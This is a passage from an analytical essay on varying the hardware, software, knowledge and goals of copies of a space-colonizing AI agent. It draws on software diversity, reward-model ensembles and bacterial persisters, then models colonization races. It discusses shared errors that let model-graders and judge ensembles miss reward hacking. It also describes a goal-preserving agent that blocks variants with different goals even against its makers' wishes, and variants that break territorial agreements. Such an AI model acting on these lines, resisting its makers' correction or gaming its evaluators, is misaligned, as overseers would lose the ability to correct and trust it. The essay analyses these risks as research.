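Models also make similar errors outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked among the three wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time.

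Models from the same company made more similar errors. But pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where they had the data, for architecture and size. One possible reason is that better models make fewer careless errors, so a larger share of their remaining errors are on questions with a tempting wrong answer. Another is that some official answers are wrong, so the researchers would count good models that agree on the right answer as sharing an error.

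Shared errors also make models worse at checking one another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the other models. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself. The effect was particularly strong for models from the grader's own company.

More recent results also suggest that separately built models make similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%. Human errors may be less alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting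 errors of three models from different companies, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range between human forecasters.

### When the specification is wrong

In several early experiments, the specification was a major source of shared faults. Bishop reports that in one German experiment, only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing did. Testing had removed most of the programmers' own mistakes but few of the faults from the specification they all followed.

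These were gaps and ambiguities, which programmers can discover when they interpret the document differently. If a specification is clear and complete but describes the wrong behavior, separate programmers who follow it will all build the wrong thing. Suppose the launch specification had mistakenly classified airliners as threats. A program that fired at every airliner would have had a perfect score, while one with a bug that prevented it from firing would have failed the test. The reference program would not have exposed the error, because it implemented the same specification.

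The experiments therefore provide evidence about design flaws but cannot reveal flawed values in the specification. If separate teams built agents to a specification that counted only bacteria as flourishing life, some agents might survive a design flaw that destroyed the others, but all the survivors would fill their galaxies with bacteria.

Writing several specifications helps only if they don't repeat the same error. One of the early UCLA experiments used three specifications in three different languages, but Knight and Leveson point out that the same person wrote all of them. Separating the teams can even make errors in the requirements harder to find. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written software versions for its 777 airliner partly for this reason. Keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system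 engineers, which is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

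## What could be allowed to differ between instances?

Instances could differ in almost anything, from the material in their processors to their goals. Controlled divergence means planning such differences and keeping them within limits. A difference protects against flaws in its own layer of the agent, but not against flaws in deeper layers that the instances still share. For example, separately written programs that follow one specification all repeat any mistake in it.

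| What differs | Flaws that become less correlated | Flaws that stay shared | Main cost | Would a goal-preserving agent accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Faults in chips, materials and power supplies | Program errors, wrong goals | Separate parts, tools and tests | Yes |
| Software for the same goal | Programming errors, security holes | Problems that defeat most designers, wrong goals | Weaker designs, extra checking | Yes, after checks |
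| Evidence and order of arguments | Mistaken theories, persuasive bad arguments | Faults in reasoning, wrong goals | Missing knowledge, repeated research | Yes, within limits |
| Interpretation of the goal | Misreadings of a vague goal | A clear goal that is wrong | Galaxies spent on wrong readings | Only where it is unsure |
| The goal itself | Value flaws | Blind spots of whoever chose the goals | Galaxies given to wrong goals, possible conflict | No, unless it is unsure what its goal should be |

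### Hardware

An agent that wants a galaxy full of flourishing life has no reason to care which chips its instances run on. If half of them use one kind of processor and half another, and a common form of radiation slowly ruins the first kind, the other half will keep working.

Using different hardware does not protect against mistakes in the program. If the two guidance units of Ariane 5 had contained processors from different manufacturers, both would still have failed when converting the same large number to 16 bits.

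Equipment that works on a different principle gives more protection than equipment from a different factory. Bishop's example is nuclear plants, which combine shutdown rods, water containing boron and a concrete containment. A fault that jams the rods doesn't stop the water from working. In CANDU reactors, two different computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, so nobody has to decide which computer is right. Bishop suggests that this kind of diversity might be a better investment than extra software versions, because it gives some defence even when the software's requirements are wrong.

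Each design needs its own spare parts, tools and tests, and each gets less use. If only a tenth of the instances have a certain reactor, a rare fault in it will probably take about ten times as long to discover.

### Software for the same goal

Two instances could have the same goal but use different programs to pursue it. Separately written programs fail together less often than copies do, though far more often than if their failures were independent. Using different programs also makes attacks harder to spread, because an attacker who finds a hole in one program can use it against every instance running that program but may need to find another hole to attack the rest. *AGI and Lock-in* names cybersecurity as its main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need, since some hacks might cause worldwide problems only where power is centralized.

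Much of the benefit comes before launch. In the Project on Diverse Software, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a protection program for a nuclear reactor. Bishop describes a later rerun in which engineers gave the programs the same inputs and compared the outputs, which exposed 31 of 33 faults. They also found a fault common to the original programs, which everyone had considered perfect, and traced it to an incorrect acceptance test. The engineers examined all three programs whenever any two disagreed. A simple vote would have rejected the odd one out, even when it was right. Instances in different galaxies can't compare programs this way, but their makers could before launch.

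Programs that work together also have to make compatible choices. When two trains approach a junction, a signalling program can stop either one, but two programs that share control must stop the same one. Engineers solve this by adding points where the programs vote, and those points limit how much the programs can differ. Instances that never control the same junction don't have this problem.

A larger drawback is that the alternative designs may be worse. Suppose the agent's best design has a 5% chance of a ruinous flaw and its second-best has an independent 8% chance. If it uses the best design everywhere, 95% of the galaxies survive on average. If it uses each design in half of them, the average is 93.5%. An agent that values every galaxy equally, and expects no instance to rescue another, should therefore copy its best design. But if one sound instance could eventually restore all the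 rest, the chance of permanent loss would be 5% with one design and 0.4% with two. The same reasoning applies to hardware, so the agent's willingness to vary its design or hardware depends on whether instances could rescue one another, or on whether each further galaxy adds less value.

The agent would also want proof that every program had the same goal. *AGI and Lock-in* describes institutions testing new systems before using them as replacements, and the agent could apply the same tests to its variants. More unusual programs would take more work to verify.

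### Evidence and the order of arguments

Instances with identical minds can reach different conclusions if they learn different things first. An instance on one ship might have the agent's whole library, while an instance on another has only raw measurements and works out its own physics. If a mistaken theory in the library leads the first instance to misdiagnose a failure, the second isn't committed to that theory and might find the real cause. The agent could also give half its instances the case for a risky technology before the case against it, and reverse the order for the others.

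The instance without the library has a fresh view, but it has to repeat centuries of research, and it may build something that the library contains a warning about. A partial library would reduce these problems. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes experiments to find the smallest change that gives a trusted system each fact or skill it needs for a job. These experiments are meant to prevent drift, but they would also show which knowledge an instance could safely do without.

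Giving instances different reading lists may not help if they share a faulty way of reasoning. An instance that underestimates rare dangers will probably do so whichever danger it studies first. No reading list will correct a flaw in their shared values either.

A goal-preserving agent still has a reason to vary what its instances learn, because it needs true beliefs to achieve its goal. It would mainly worry about arguments that could change that goal, so it would probably let its instances differ more in what they learn about reactor physics than about moral philosophy.

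### Interpretation of the goal

Instances that store a vague goal identically can still interpret it differently, which can keep them from all making the same mistake. All the faults that testing found in the original reactor programs came from gaps and ambiguities in the specification, but the teams had filled the gaps in different ways. Bishop reports that five of the faults appeared in only one program and two appeared in two programs.

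Reward models in machine learning are a closer comparison. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers, so several reward models trained on the same choices are several interpretations of what the same people want. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks. They pretrained five base models, which is the first stage of training and uses general text, and then fine-tuned each one five times. Only the random starting conditions differed.

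The 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar examples. They disagreed much more about answers that another system had picked, or learned to produce, because one of the 25 scored them highly. On two of the tasks, models from different pretraining runs chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Five models that had differed since pretraining performed better as a group than five that differed only in fine-tuning, and both groups outperformed a single model. Differences that begin earlier seem to give more protection.

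Some errors remained in every model. Systems trained on the teams' combined scores wrote summaries that were too short when the aim was factual accuracy, and too long when it was general quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model trained on the combined judgments of several models. The trained model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell, while the score from its judges kept rising.

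Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement can't reveal this kind of error. Suppose each of *J* judges scores a plan with an error made of two independent parts: *c*, which all the judges share, and *u*, which is separate for each judge. Then

variance of the average error = Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*J*

expected disagreement = Var(*u*) × (*J* − 1)/*J*,

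where disagreement is the average squared distance between a judge's score and the group's average. Adding judges shrinks the effect of *u* but not of *c*, and *c* doesn't appear in the disagreement at all.

For example, ten instances might each give a plan 90 points out of 100. The plan might deserve 90, or it might deserve 10, with all ten instances overrating it by 80. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation that uses only the scores can show which is true.

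Searching through more plans makes the problem worse, because the search can find plans that all the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab show that if very large errors are rare enough, the expected overrating of the winning plan is at most a constant plus √(2*v* log *K*), where *K* is the number of plans and *v* limits the spread of the judges' average error. Going from a thousand plans to a million multiplies the second term by about 1.4. The term would be larger still for an agent that chose among vast numbers of plans for a galaxy.

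To find an error they all share, the judges need an outside standard. The random errors of a single standard would look exactly like a shared error, so Afrin and Shihab recommend two standards that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact check and a judge that took no part in the scoring. An exact check exists for arithmetic but not for whether a galaxy is flourishing. The nearest substitute might be the judgment of people who had no part in choosing the goal.

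How much an agent would lose if its instances interpreted its goal differently depends on the goal. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a system for preventing the use of weapons of mass destruction need not judge every borderline case as its makers would, as long as it stops the clear ones. An agent that wants as much of something as possible would be less tolerant, because an instance with a slightly different interpretation might fill a galaxy with something the agent considers worthless. Such an agent would have a reason to allow a second interpretation only if it was unsure about the first.

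### The goal itself

Only a difference in goals can prevent a clear but mistaken goal from being pursued in every galaxy. Suppose a third of the instances count only bacteria as flourishing life, a third count all living things, and a third count only conscious beings. If counting only bacteria is a mistake, a third of the galaxies are lost to it instead of all of them.

An agent that already cares only about bacteria would see this plan as giving away two-thirds of the galaxies. Omohundro's argument implies that it would refuse, even if it knew its makers would have approved.

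An agent that was unsure what its goal should be might let its instances pursue different goals, though uncertainty alone is not enough. Suppose it thinks goal A is right with 60% probability and goal B with 40%, and that a galaxy devoted to the wrong goal is worth nothing. If every galaxy counts equally, devoting them all to A achieves 60% of the maximum value on average, while a 60–40 split achieves only 52%, so the agent would choose A everywhere. If value instead rises with the square root of the share of galaxies devoted to the right goal, the best plan gives about 69% of them to A and achieves 72% on average, compared with 60% for A alone. If the instances could later find out which goal was right, they might do better still by staying undecided until then.

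The makers can choose different goals for different instances before they fix any goal. Once they have built an agent that is certain of its goal and controls the making of further instances, that agent has a reason to block any variant with a different goal. It also has a reason to block variants that interpret the goal differently, if it considers its own interpretation settled. The makers can leave differences in hardware, software and reading lists until later, because the agent itself may want to vary them.

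Makers who disagree about values might prefer a compromise. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that they could jointly design AI systems that embody all their interests and give those systems the power to enforce the agreement. But if every instance follows the same compromise, they all share any mistake the makers made in drafting it. Giving different goals to instances in different galaxies avoids this but risks conflict between them.

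### Updates that arrive in stages

Instances that are meant to stay alike can still adopt an update at different times, so that the first ones test it for the rest. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, adopted this approach after two failures in which faulty settings spread almost instantly to hundreds of data centres. According to InfoQ (2026), the first outage, on 18 November 2025, disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes. The second, on 5 December, affected about 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes.

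Most configuration changes at Cloudflare now spread gradually, while software monitors for problems and can restore the previous settings automatically. One of its services sends changes to free customers first and to the most critical groups more slowly. Staged releases can still be frequent. This service started more than 50 in one seven-day period. If part of the network can't read its new settings, it keeps using the old ones where possible.

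A coordinating agent could do the same, with longer waits. Suppose home broadcasts a new reactor design, and only an instance four light-years away builds it at once. If that reactor fails after 1,000 years, the news reaches home about 1,008 years after the broadcast. Home then sends a warning, which reaches each instance about 1,008 years after the design did. An instance that waits 1,010 years after receiving the design will therefore get the warning in time, even in Andromeda. If the test took place in Andromeda instead, instances near home would have to wait about five million years longer.

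Testing a design at home before broadcasting it could reveal a fault that would appear anywhere. Early adopters in many places are more useful for finding faults that depend on local conditions. If one star system in a hundred has the conditions that trigger a fault, about 300 early adopters are needed for a 95% chance that at least one will encounter them.

Information could also be introduced in stages. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that when many copies need to learn something important, an institution could teach a few of them first and check whether their goals have changed. The testers might have to learn the same information, which could change their goals too. But if even a few testers were unaffected and suspicious, they could raise the alarm, and the institution could reset everyone involved. Alternatively, testers could monitor chosen parts of a copy's mind for signs of changed goals,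 without seeing the information themselves.

The agent would have little reason to object to any of this, since it can choose how long to wait. But good updates would arrive late, which could matter for an urgent repair. Both changes behind the 2025 outages were meant to improve security or detect bots, where a slow response can also do harm.

Rolling back doesn't fix a flaw that was present when the agent was first copied, because the earlier versions have it too. The 2025 outages suggest a partial exception. Cloudflare attributes both to code that assumed its inputs would always be valid, a mistake the new settings exposed. If an update triggers an old design flaw, staging the update can keep the trigger from reaching every instance at once. Staging doesn't help this way if ordinary conditions trigger the flaw, or if it is a value flaw, which needs no trigger.

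### How bacteria hedge their bets

When an antibiotic kills most of a population of genetically identical bacteria, a small fraction often survives because it behaves differently from the rest. These cells, called persisters, are not resistant mutants, since the population that grows back from them is as sensitive to the drug as before.

In 2004, researchers filmed single cells of a strain of *Escherichia coli* that produces unusually many persisters. They let the cells grow, added the antibiotic ampicillin for five hours, washed it out and traced the survivors back through the film. The persisters had stopped growing before the drug was added, which made them hard to kill because ampicillin mainly attacks growing cells. The drug took about 25 minutes to kill 63% of the normal cells and about six hours to kill the same proportion of the persisters. At those rates, five hours of treatment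 would leave about six in a million normal cells alive, compared with 43% of the persisters.

Dormancy is a disadvantage in good times. When the researchers moved cells of this strain to fresh food, most began growing after about 40 minutes, while the persisters took about 14 hours. A population made up only of persisters would quickly fall behind, but a population needs very few of them. *Population Dynamics of Bacterial Persistence* (Patra and Klumpp, 2013) shows that if switching is rare, the population's growth rate falls by only about the rate at which normal cells become persisters. Suppose cells that grow at a rate of 2 per hour switch at 0.001 per hour. The population then grows only 0.05% more slowly, and about one cell in 2,000 is dormant. During a long treatment, the population eventually dies at the persisters' slow rate rather than the normal cells' faster one. Patra and Klumpp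 conclude that persisters should benefit the population if stress recurs regularly.

A mathematical model from 2005 shows how often cells should switch if their surroundings change at random. If each condition has one state that suits it best, the best rate of switching from the state for condition *j* to the state for condition *i* is

*H*ᵢⱼ = *b*ᵢⱼ/*τ*ⱼ,

where *τ*ⱼ is how long condition *j* lasts on average and *b*ᵢⱼ is the probability that condition *i* comes next. If a drug-free period lasts 1,000 hours on average and gives way to an antibiotic one time in five, the best rate into the state that survives the antibiotic is 0.2/1,000, or 0.0002 per hour. The formula assumes that conditions change slowly enough for the population to settle between changes.

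Cells could instead sense a change and respond to it, but they would have to maintain the sensor all the time. Suppose two conditions alternate, cells grow at a rate of 1 per hour in the right state and not at all in the wrong one, and cells with a sensor switch to the right state at a rate of 1 per hour. According to the model, if each condition lasts 100 hours on average, a sensor is worth having as long as maintaining it reduces the growth rate by less than about 4%. If each lasts 10,000 hours, the limit falls to about 0.09%. Random variety is therefore most useful against rare changes. *Adaptive noise* adds that random variety works best when information about the environment is poor, absent or takes too many resources to process.

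A cell population can keep some cells dormant as a hedge against threats it has poor information about. The coordinating agent has poor information about its undiscovered flaws, so variety among its instances makes some sense for the same reason. But the growing and dormant cells share a genome, and anything that kills both can wipe out the whole population. Dormancy doesn't change the genome, much as different hardware or reading lists wouldn't change the agent's goal.

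Bacteria have another advantage over the agent. *Adaptive noise* points out that their switching is not necessarily random in the ordinary sense, because natural selection has in effect recorded how often their ancestors met each environment. The agent has no such history of civilizations lost to its own flaws, so it would have to guess which differences would help and how many instances should have each. Its surviving instances might also need millions of years to resettle what the others had lost, while a few bacteria can restore a population in days.

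### A chosen set or open-ended drift

Biologists disagree about whether persisters exist because variety is useful. *Evolution of Bacterial Persistence to Antibiotics during a 50,000-Generation Experiment* (Mathé-Hubert, Amia and colleagues, 2022) describes two possible explanations. Persistence may be a way of hedging against unpredictable environments, or it may result from an unavoidable minimum rate of cellular errors that leave some cells barely active. A coordinating agent could likewise get variety from variants chosen in advance or from drift.

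The best argument for drift is that a chosen set of differences reflects only the dangers its designers could imagine. Instances that changed freely for a billion years might develop defences nobody had thought of. But drift isn't limited to useful differences in hardware or software. It can also change the goal, and nobody can test the drifted instances before launch because they don't exist yet.

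Makers can test a chosen set of variants before launch and record which instances use which design. If one kind of reactor fails, people at home then know exactly which instances to warn. The set also stays within its limits if each instance preserves its own variant, using the same error correction that would otherwise keep all of them alike. Goal preservation is then compatible with variety, as long as the makers introduce the variety before preservation begins.

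The set of designs can be small. After the first few, most of the remaining risk comes from flaws they all share, as it does with identical copies, so reducing that shared risk is more useful than adding another variant.

### Who chooses the variants?

Variants created by one designer are likely to share that designer's blind spots. A designer who has never thought of a certain danger will include a variant that survives it only by luck, and one who is wrong about what matters may give the variants different goals that are all wrong in the same way. The problem is worse if the agent chooses the variants itself, because it will judge them by the goal it already has.

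A formula that Afrin and Shihab use for groups of judges gives a rough idea of the loss. If *J* judges are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is *ρ*, their average score is only as accurate as that of

*J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*)

judges with uncorrelated errors. With a correlation of 0.2, ten judges are worth about 3.6 independent ones and a thousand are worth just under five. If the correlation falls to 0.05, ten are worth about 6.9 and a thousand nearly 20. The formula describes averaged scores and not the survival of galaxies, but it suggests why a designer who keeps adding similar variants would soon gain very little.

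The makers could have several independent groups, with different traditions and methods, each design a variant without seeing the others' drafts and train it on different material. This should help, but the variants could still share errors. Language models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, and human groups might share assumptions that none of them questions.

Someone also has to decide which variants may leave. If every group's variants must pass the same test of good values, a mistake in that test can remove the sound variants and keep the flawed ones. The incorrect acceptance test in the reactor project let the same fault into separately written programs. A safer test would check only whether a variant would respect limits on what it may do to the others, and the group that designed it would choose its goals. The groups would have to agree on those limits before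 any one agent could choose for all of them.

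## Would differences between instances restart the race?

Most differences that makers could plan between instances would not restart the race. Two instances with different reactors have nothing to fight over if both want the same thing done with every galaxy. Even instances with identical designs can race, though, if each wants galaxies for itself.

### What a race needs

A colonization race, in which settlers burn resources to arrive first, requires four conditions: some resources are unclaimed, the first to arrive gains something a later arrival can't easily take away, settlers care about their own share, and no rule binds them all. The coordinating agent was meant to remove the last two. An instance that cares only about how many galaxies flourish, and not about who runs them, gains nothing by beating an equally good instance to a star.

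Exact copies of an agent can become rivals if their goal refers to the agent itself. Suppose the makers tell the agent to fill "my region" with flourishing life. While there is one agent, the phrase refers to one place. After ten ships have carried copies away, it refers to a different place for each copy, and each has a reason to enlarge its own region at its neighbours' expense. They are rivals even though the stored goal hasn't drifted in any of them.

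A goal can mention a particular place without restarting the race. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) discusses Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that cares only about a small volume of space, such as its home planet. It would still want resources from other galaxies, to compute better uses for the planet and to fortify it. Its copies would all serve the same planet, so they would have no reason to race one another.

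They would also have no reason to go very far. Because space is expanding, a colony beyond a certain distance can never get a signal home. If settlers spread at nearly the speed of light, seven-eighths of the volume they eventually fill is beyond that distance, and those galaxies would be worthless to such an agent. In Olson's contrasting case, each colony has its own reason to settle the next galaxy. That expansion continues however much the colonies' goals drift, but neighbours that each have their own reason to expand can also become rivals.

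An impartial goal, one that counts every galaxy equally whoever runs it, removes most of the motive to race, but some may remain if instances disagree about methods. Suppose instance A thinks its own habitats have a 95% chance of lasting but gives instance B's only 80%. A would then think it worth burning up to about 16% of a galaxy's resources to get there before B. B might favor its own habitats in the same way. Giving instances different evidence, which was supposed to make their failures more independent, could therefore cause a mild race. An instance would trust its own estimate less if it remembered that its makers planned the differences because nobody knew which design was best.

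Differences in goals are more dangerous. An instance that counts only bacteria as flourishing life and one that counts only conscious beings would each regard most of the other's galaxies as wasted. So although neither is selfish, each has as strong a reason to grab galaxies as a selfish agent would.

### Can a patient settler keep up with a wasteful one?

In Hanson's 1998 model, racing settlers burn most of what they reach. Shulman argued in 2012 that a civilization with better uses for its galaxies could keep almost its full share, even against a rival that cared only about expansion.

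Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start to expand at about the same time. One wants to turn star systems into large numbers of happy lives, and the other wants only to spread as fast as possible. The first can imitate the second by travelling at close to maximum speed until it has reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then starting to create happy lives.

Its probes have to carry instructions for this later stage. But any probe that can build an industry in an empty galaxy must already carry an AI program, star maps and a technical library, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The extra instructions might add one part in a billion to that. The rest of the probe could weigh orders of magnitude more than its data store, so Shulman guessed that the extra goals might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion. At that rate,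 probes with the extra goals would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind single-minded ones over 10 billion light-years. Meteorite impacts and uneven distances between stars would matter more.

This tiny handicap would decide the race only over distances much larger than the reachable universe. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the present radius of the reachable universe at 16.5 billion light-years. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the same boundary at a redshift of about 1.8, a measure of how much the expansion of space has stretched a galaxy's light. Over 16.5 billion light-years, a handicap of one part in a trillion would leave the slower probes less than two-hundredths of a light-year behind. Over a trillion trillion light-years, they would fall a trillion light-years behind, and the faster probes would enclose them.

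Hanson replied that this could work for a patient civilization that controlled a large part of the frontier at the start. It would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use each oasis for its own purposes only after the frontier had moved too far ahead for that oasis to make a difference. Hanson thought this would take great foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Shulman's answer is convincing for goal-preserving instances, because the patience would be part of the goal.

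Patience doesn't prevent all losses from the race. Shulman expected the better civilization to burn resources early on wherever that gained enough ground, and to cut back as the reachable universe filled up. Nobody who wants to use the last galaxies has a reason to burn them, because there is nothing further to reach. Even with no waste, the better civilization would get only about half of the galaxies, whereas it would have had all of them without a rival.

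*Space races* suggests that fuel for faster ships need not use up much of the reachable universe. Beyond a certain speed, dust and radiation make going faster impractical, so extra fuel no longer helps. Rivals at that limit might still waste any amount of resources by sending more and more ships, like gamblers buying lottery tickets. *Space races* also warns that using resources too early could lose most of their value, because a given amount of energy could do vastly more computing in the cold far future.

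### Selection among planned variants

Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* gives three conditions for evolution to shape the settlers at the frontier. Their "personalities", meaning their goals and strategies, must vary enough and stay stable enough from one generation to the next, and there must be enough generations. Controlled divergence supplies the variation and goal preservation supplies the stability, so the makers would be relying on there being too few generations for evolution to take hold.

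Suppose one variant starts with a tenth of the frontier and gains 1% on the others in each generation. After ten generations it holds about 11% of the frontier, and after a thousand it holds more than 99.9%. But direct flights from home to distant galaxies would leave selection little time to work, whereas Hanson assumed short hops. He claimed only that there was at least a 5% chance that all his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants.

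Even in Hanson's scenario, settlers who fall far behind can give up the chase and develop the oasis where they are. Competition at the frontier selects only weakly against leaving colonists behind, because they need only a tiny fraction of the resources. A moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would require. A region's later population therefore depends mainly on which early settlers left somebody there. Hanson referred Shulman to this part of the chapter, and it supports Shulman's conclusion, since a variant that always left a few caretakers could hold a great deal of territory behind the frontier.

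Variants that wanted to avoid a race would have to reach an agreement before they left, though. While home is still growing or innovating rapidly, it can send richer and more advanced ships to overrun settlers who break the rules. As growth and innovation slow, home loses that power over settlers who are far enough ahead.

### Rivals that cannot be bargained with

Some rivals would have no interest in an agreement. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that people often confuse. In one, a negative-sum race, every competitor would prefer everyone to slow down, so all could gain from a binding agreement. Carlsmith's examples include Hanson's scenario of burning the cosmic commons.

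The second problem arises when good values are a handicap. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, they aren't a handicap, because an agent with good values can copy whatever works for its rivals and then use the resources differently. Shulman's patient civilization does this. Carlsmith doubts that this always works. A "locust-like" agent values growth and consumption for their own sake, so it might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy would have to match this waste or fall behind. It couldn't bargain with the locust to slow the race and waste less, because the locust doesn't see the burning as a loss.

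Good values might be a handicap in other ways too. An agent might refuse to lie or to use methods that cause suffering, or it might have frail humans to protect. Another of Carlsmith's examples is especially relevant to variants. An agent that doesn't care whether its values drift saves the resources needed to prevent drift, so a variant that neglected its error correction might gain on more careful ones.

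Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least against locust-like values, and finds this frightening. The power to suppress such agents could also produce tyranny or stagnation. Makers of variants have an easier task at first, because they can leave locust-like goals out of the set. They would still have to keep the variants from drifting towards those goals, because Carlsmith thinks competition tends to favour agents that start valuing power and growth for their own sake.

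How much a locust could take also depends on whether it can capture galaxies that others already hold. A commenter on the talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defenders have the advantage in space, and therefore estimated that unrestrained competition with locusts would lose only about 20% of the value. The commenter also listed possible exceptions, such as large structures that can't dodge incoming weapons. Carlsmith was surprised at how confident people were about space warfare, which nobody has ever seen.

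### Why easy defence makes arriving first more valuable

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes what would happen if star systems were much easier to defend than to attack. Whoever held a system first could keep it indefinitely, unless they traded it or gave it away. The first allocation would therefore matter enormously, whatever method people used. If systems went to whoever reached them first, the groups that were most powerful when settlement began would stay powerful. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. A more principled procedure might also be misguided, and its results would last just as long.

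Easy defence removes the reason to invade a settled galaxy, but it strengthens the reason to reach an empty one first. Arriving a day early would be worth little if attackers could take the galaxy later, but if they can't, that day could decide who owns it for trillions of years. MacAskill's argument therefore supports peace among variants only if they already agree about who gets what, or if nobody can arrive early at someone else's galaxy.

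MacAskill notes that past advantages in defence, such as castles and trenches, were temporary. Advanced technology might produce a lasting one, but makers who relied on this would be assuming that no variant would ever invent a way to attack that takes few resources.

### Ten variants with 100 galaxies each

Suppose the makers build ten variants and assign each 100 galaxies before launch. Variant A could use faster ships to reach ten of variant B's galaxies first, but those ships would use up resources worth five galaxies. B could do the same to A. If each cares only about its own holdings, their results in galaxies are as follows.

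| | B keeps the agreement | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the agreement | A 100, B 100 | A 90, B 105 |
| A breaks it | A 105, B 90 | A 95, B 95 |

A and B each gain five galaxies by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does. If both break it, each ends up five galaxies worse off than if both had kept it, which is Carlsmith's negative-sum race. If all ten variants each took ten galaxies from a neighbour, they would use up the equivalent of 50 galaxies and none would gain territory.

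By contrast, variants that share an impartial goal and trust one another's methods have no reason to commit a breach, because it would move ten galaxies from one good use to another and waste five.

Many variants would be somewhere in between. Suppose A values a galaxy that B controls at a fraction *s* of one it controls itself. By taking ten galaxies, A gains 10(1 − *s*) and loses 5, so the breach is worthwhile only if *s* is less than one-half. Makers who want different goals could therefore choose ones that overlap enough that stealing would lose more than it gains. Bacteria-only and consciousness-only variants probably wouldn't overlap enough, but two variants that both valued conscious life and disagreed about how much animals matter might.

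Punishment would add little. B discovers the breach when its own ship arrives and finds A already there. An ally a billion light-years away sees the breach a little more than a billion years later, since space expands while the light is travelling. If the ally sends a fleet, A will have held the galaxies for more than two billion years by the time the fleet arrives. Retaking them might take more resources than they would yield. According to *Space races*, a defender could also destroy the resources to keep an invader from profiting. A would know all this before it broke the agreement, so only an ally whose goals required it to punish breaches, even at a loss, could make a credible threat.

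According to Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) in *Outrunning the law*, groups in deep space would most likely respond to pursuers by fleeing at a significant fraction of the speed of light or by expanding en masse and claiming as many resources as possible. Either response would make a breach harder to reverse.

Home often couldn't respond at all. If settlers spread at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, Olson shows that the proportion of the final volume from which a new colony and home can exchange at least *n* one-way signals is

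1/(1 + *vn*)³.

Home needs *n* = 2 to receive news of a breach and send back an answer. At nearly the speed of light, this is possible in only 1/27 of the volume, or about 4%. Ships sent to intervene would be slower than a signal, so they could reach even less of the volume in time.

Neighbouring variants could watch each other much more easily than distant ones. Our galaxy and NGC 300, about six million light-years away, could exchange about 2,770 signals before cosmic expansion cuts off contact. The makers could mix the variants' territories so that each had several others nearby to watch it, but this would also create more borders for them to dispute.

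Removing the motive before launch would be safer than relying on punishment for breaches afterwards. Each of the following safeguards removes the motive but has a drawback.

| Safeguard | How it discourages a race | Its price |
|---|---|---|
| Territory fixed in advance | Leaves no galaxy unclaimed | Neighbours may be unable to use or rescue a failed variant's galaxies |
| A shared core of frontier rules | Binds every variant from within | A flaw in the core reaches every variant |
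| Divergence delayed until instances are out of reach | Makes it impossible to take another's galaxies | Instances are alike until then and can't help one another afterwards |

### Fixing territory in advance

A map is more useful if it makes breaches physically difficult. The makers could check each ship's destination, then launch a ship directly to every galaxy on the list at the highest practical speed. If a variant later sent a ship from one of its own galaxies to a neighbour's, that ship would nearly always arrive after the owner's, which had left first and taken the direct route. The owner could then keep the galaxy if defending it took few resources.

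The ships have to travel close to the speed limit. In an example from *Space races*, one group spends most of a solar system's resources on reaching a place 200 light-years away at 83% of the speed of light, and arrives after 240 years. A second group can reach only 55% at first, so the trip would take it over 360 years. Instead, it first gathers resources from nearby stars, uses them to launch a faster ship, and arrives after 214 years. A variant could overtake slow-moving neighbours in the same way.

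Direct flights might take little energy. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to every reachable galaxy beyond it, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's output. Slower ships would gradually lose speed as space expands. According to *Space races*, a ship launched at half the speed of light and never re-accelerated could reach about 4 billion light-years. If it stopped every billion years to get back up to speed, it could reach about 7.5 billion. It could also change course at each stop.

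The bigger problem arises when a variant fails. Suppose a design flaw destroys every habitat in B's 100 galaxies. If the others must never enter B's territory, the galaxies stay empty, and the sound variants can't provide the rescue that made independence so valuable. If they may enter abandoned galaxies, each neighbour has a motive to conclude that B is dead when it has only stopped transmitting. The rule could require millions of years of silence and clear signs of ruin before anyone entered, and it could name an heir to each galaxy in advance to prevent a race. Neither measure would help if B were thriving but had a flaw in its values, since B would then defend its territory as well as any sound variant.

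### A shared core of frontier rules

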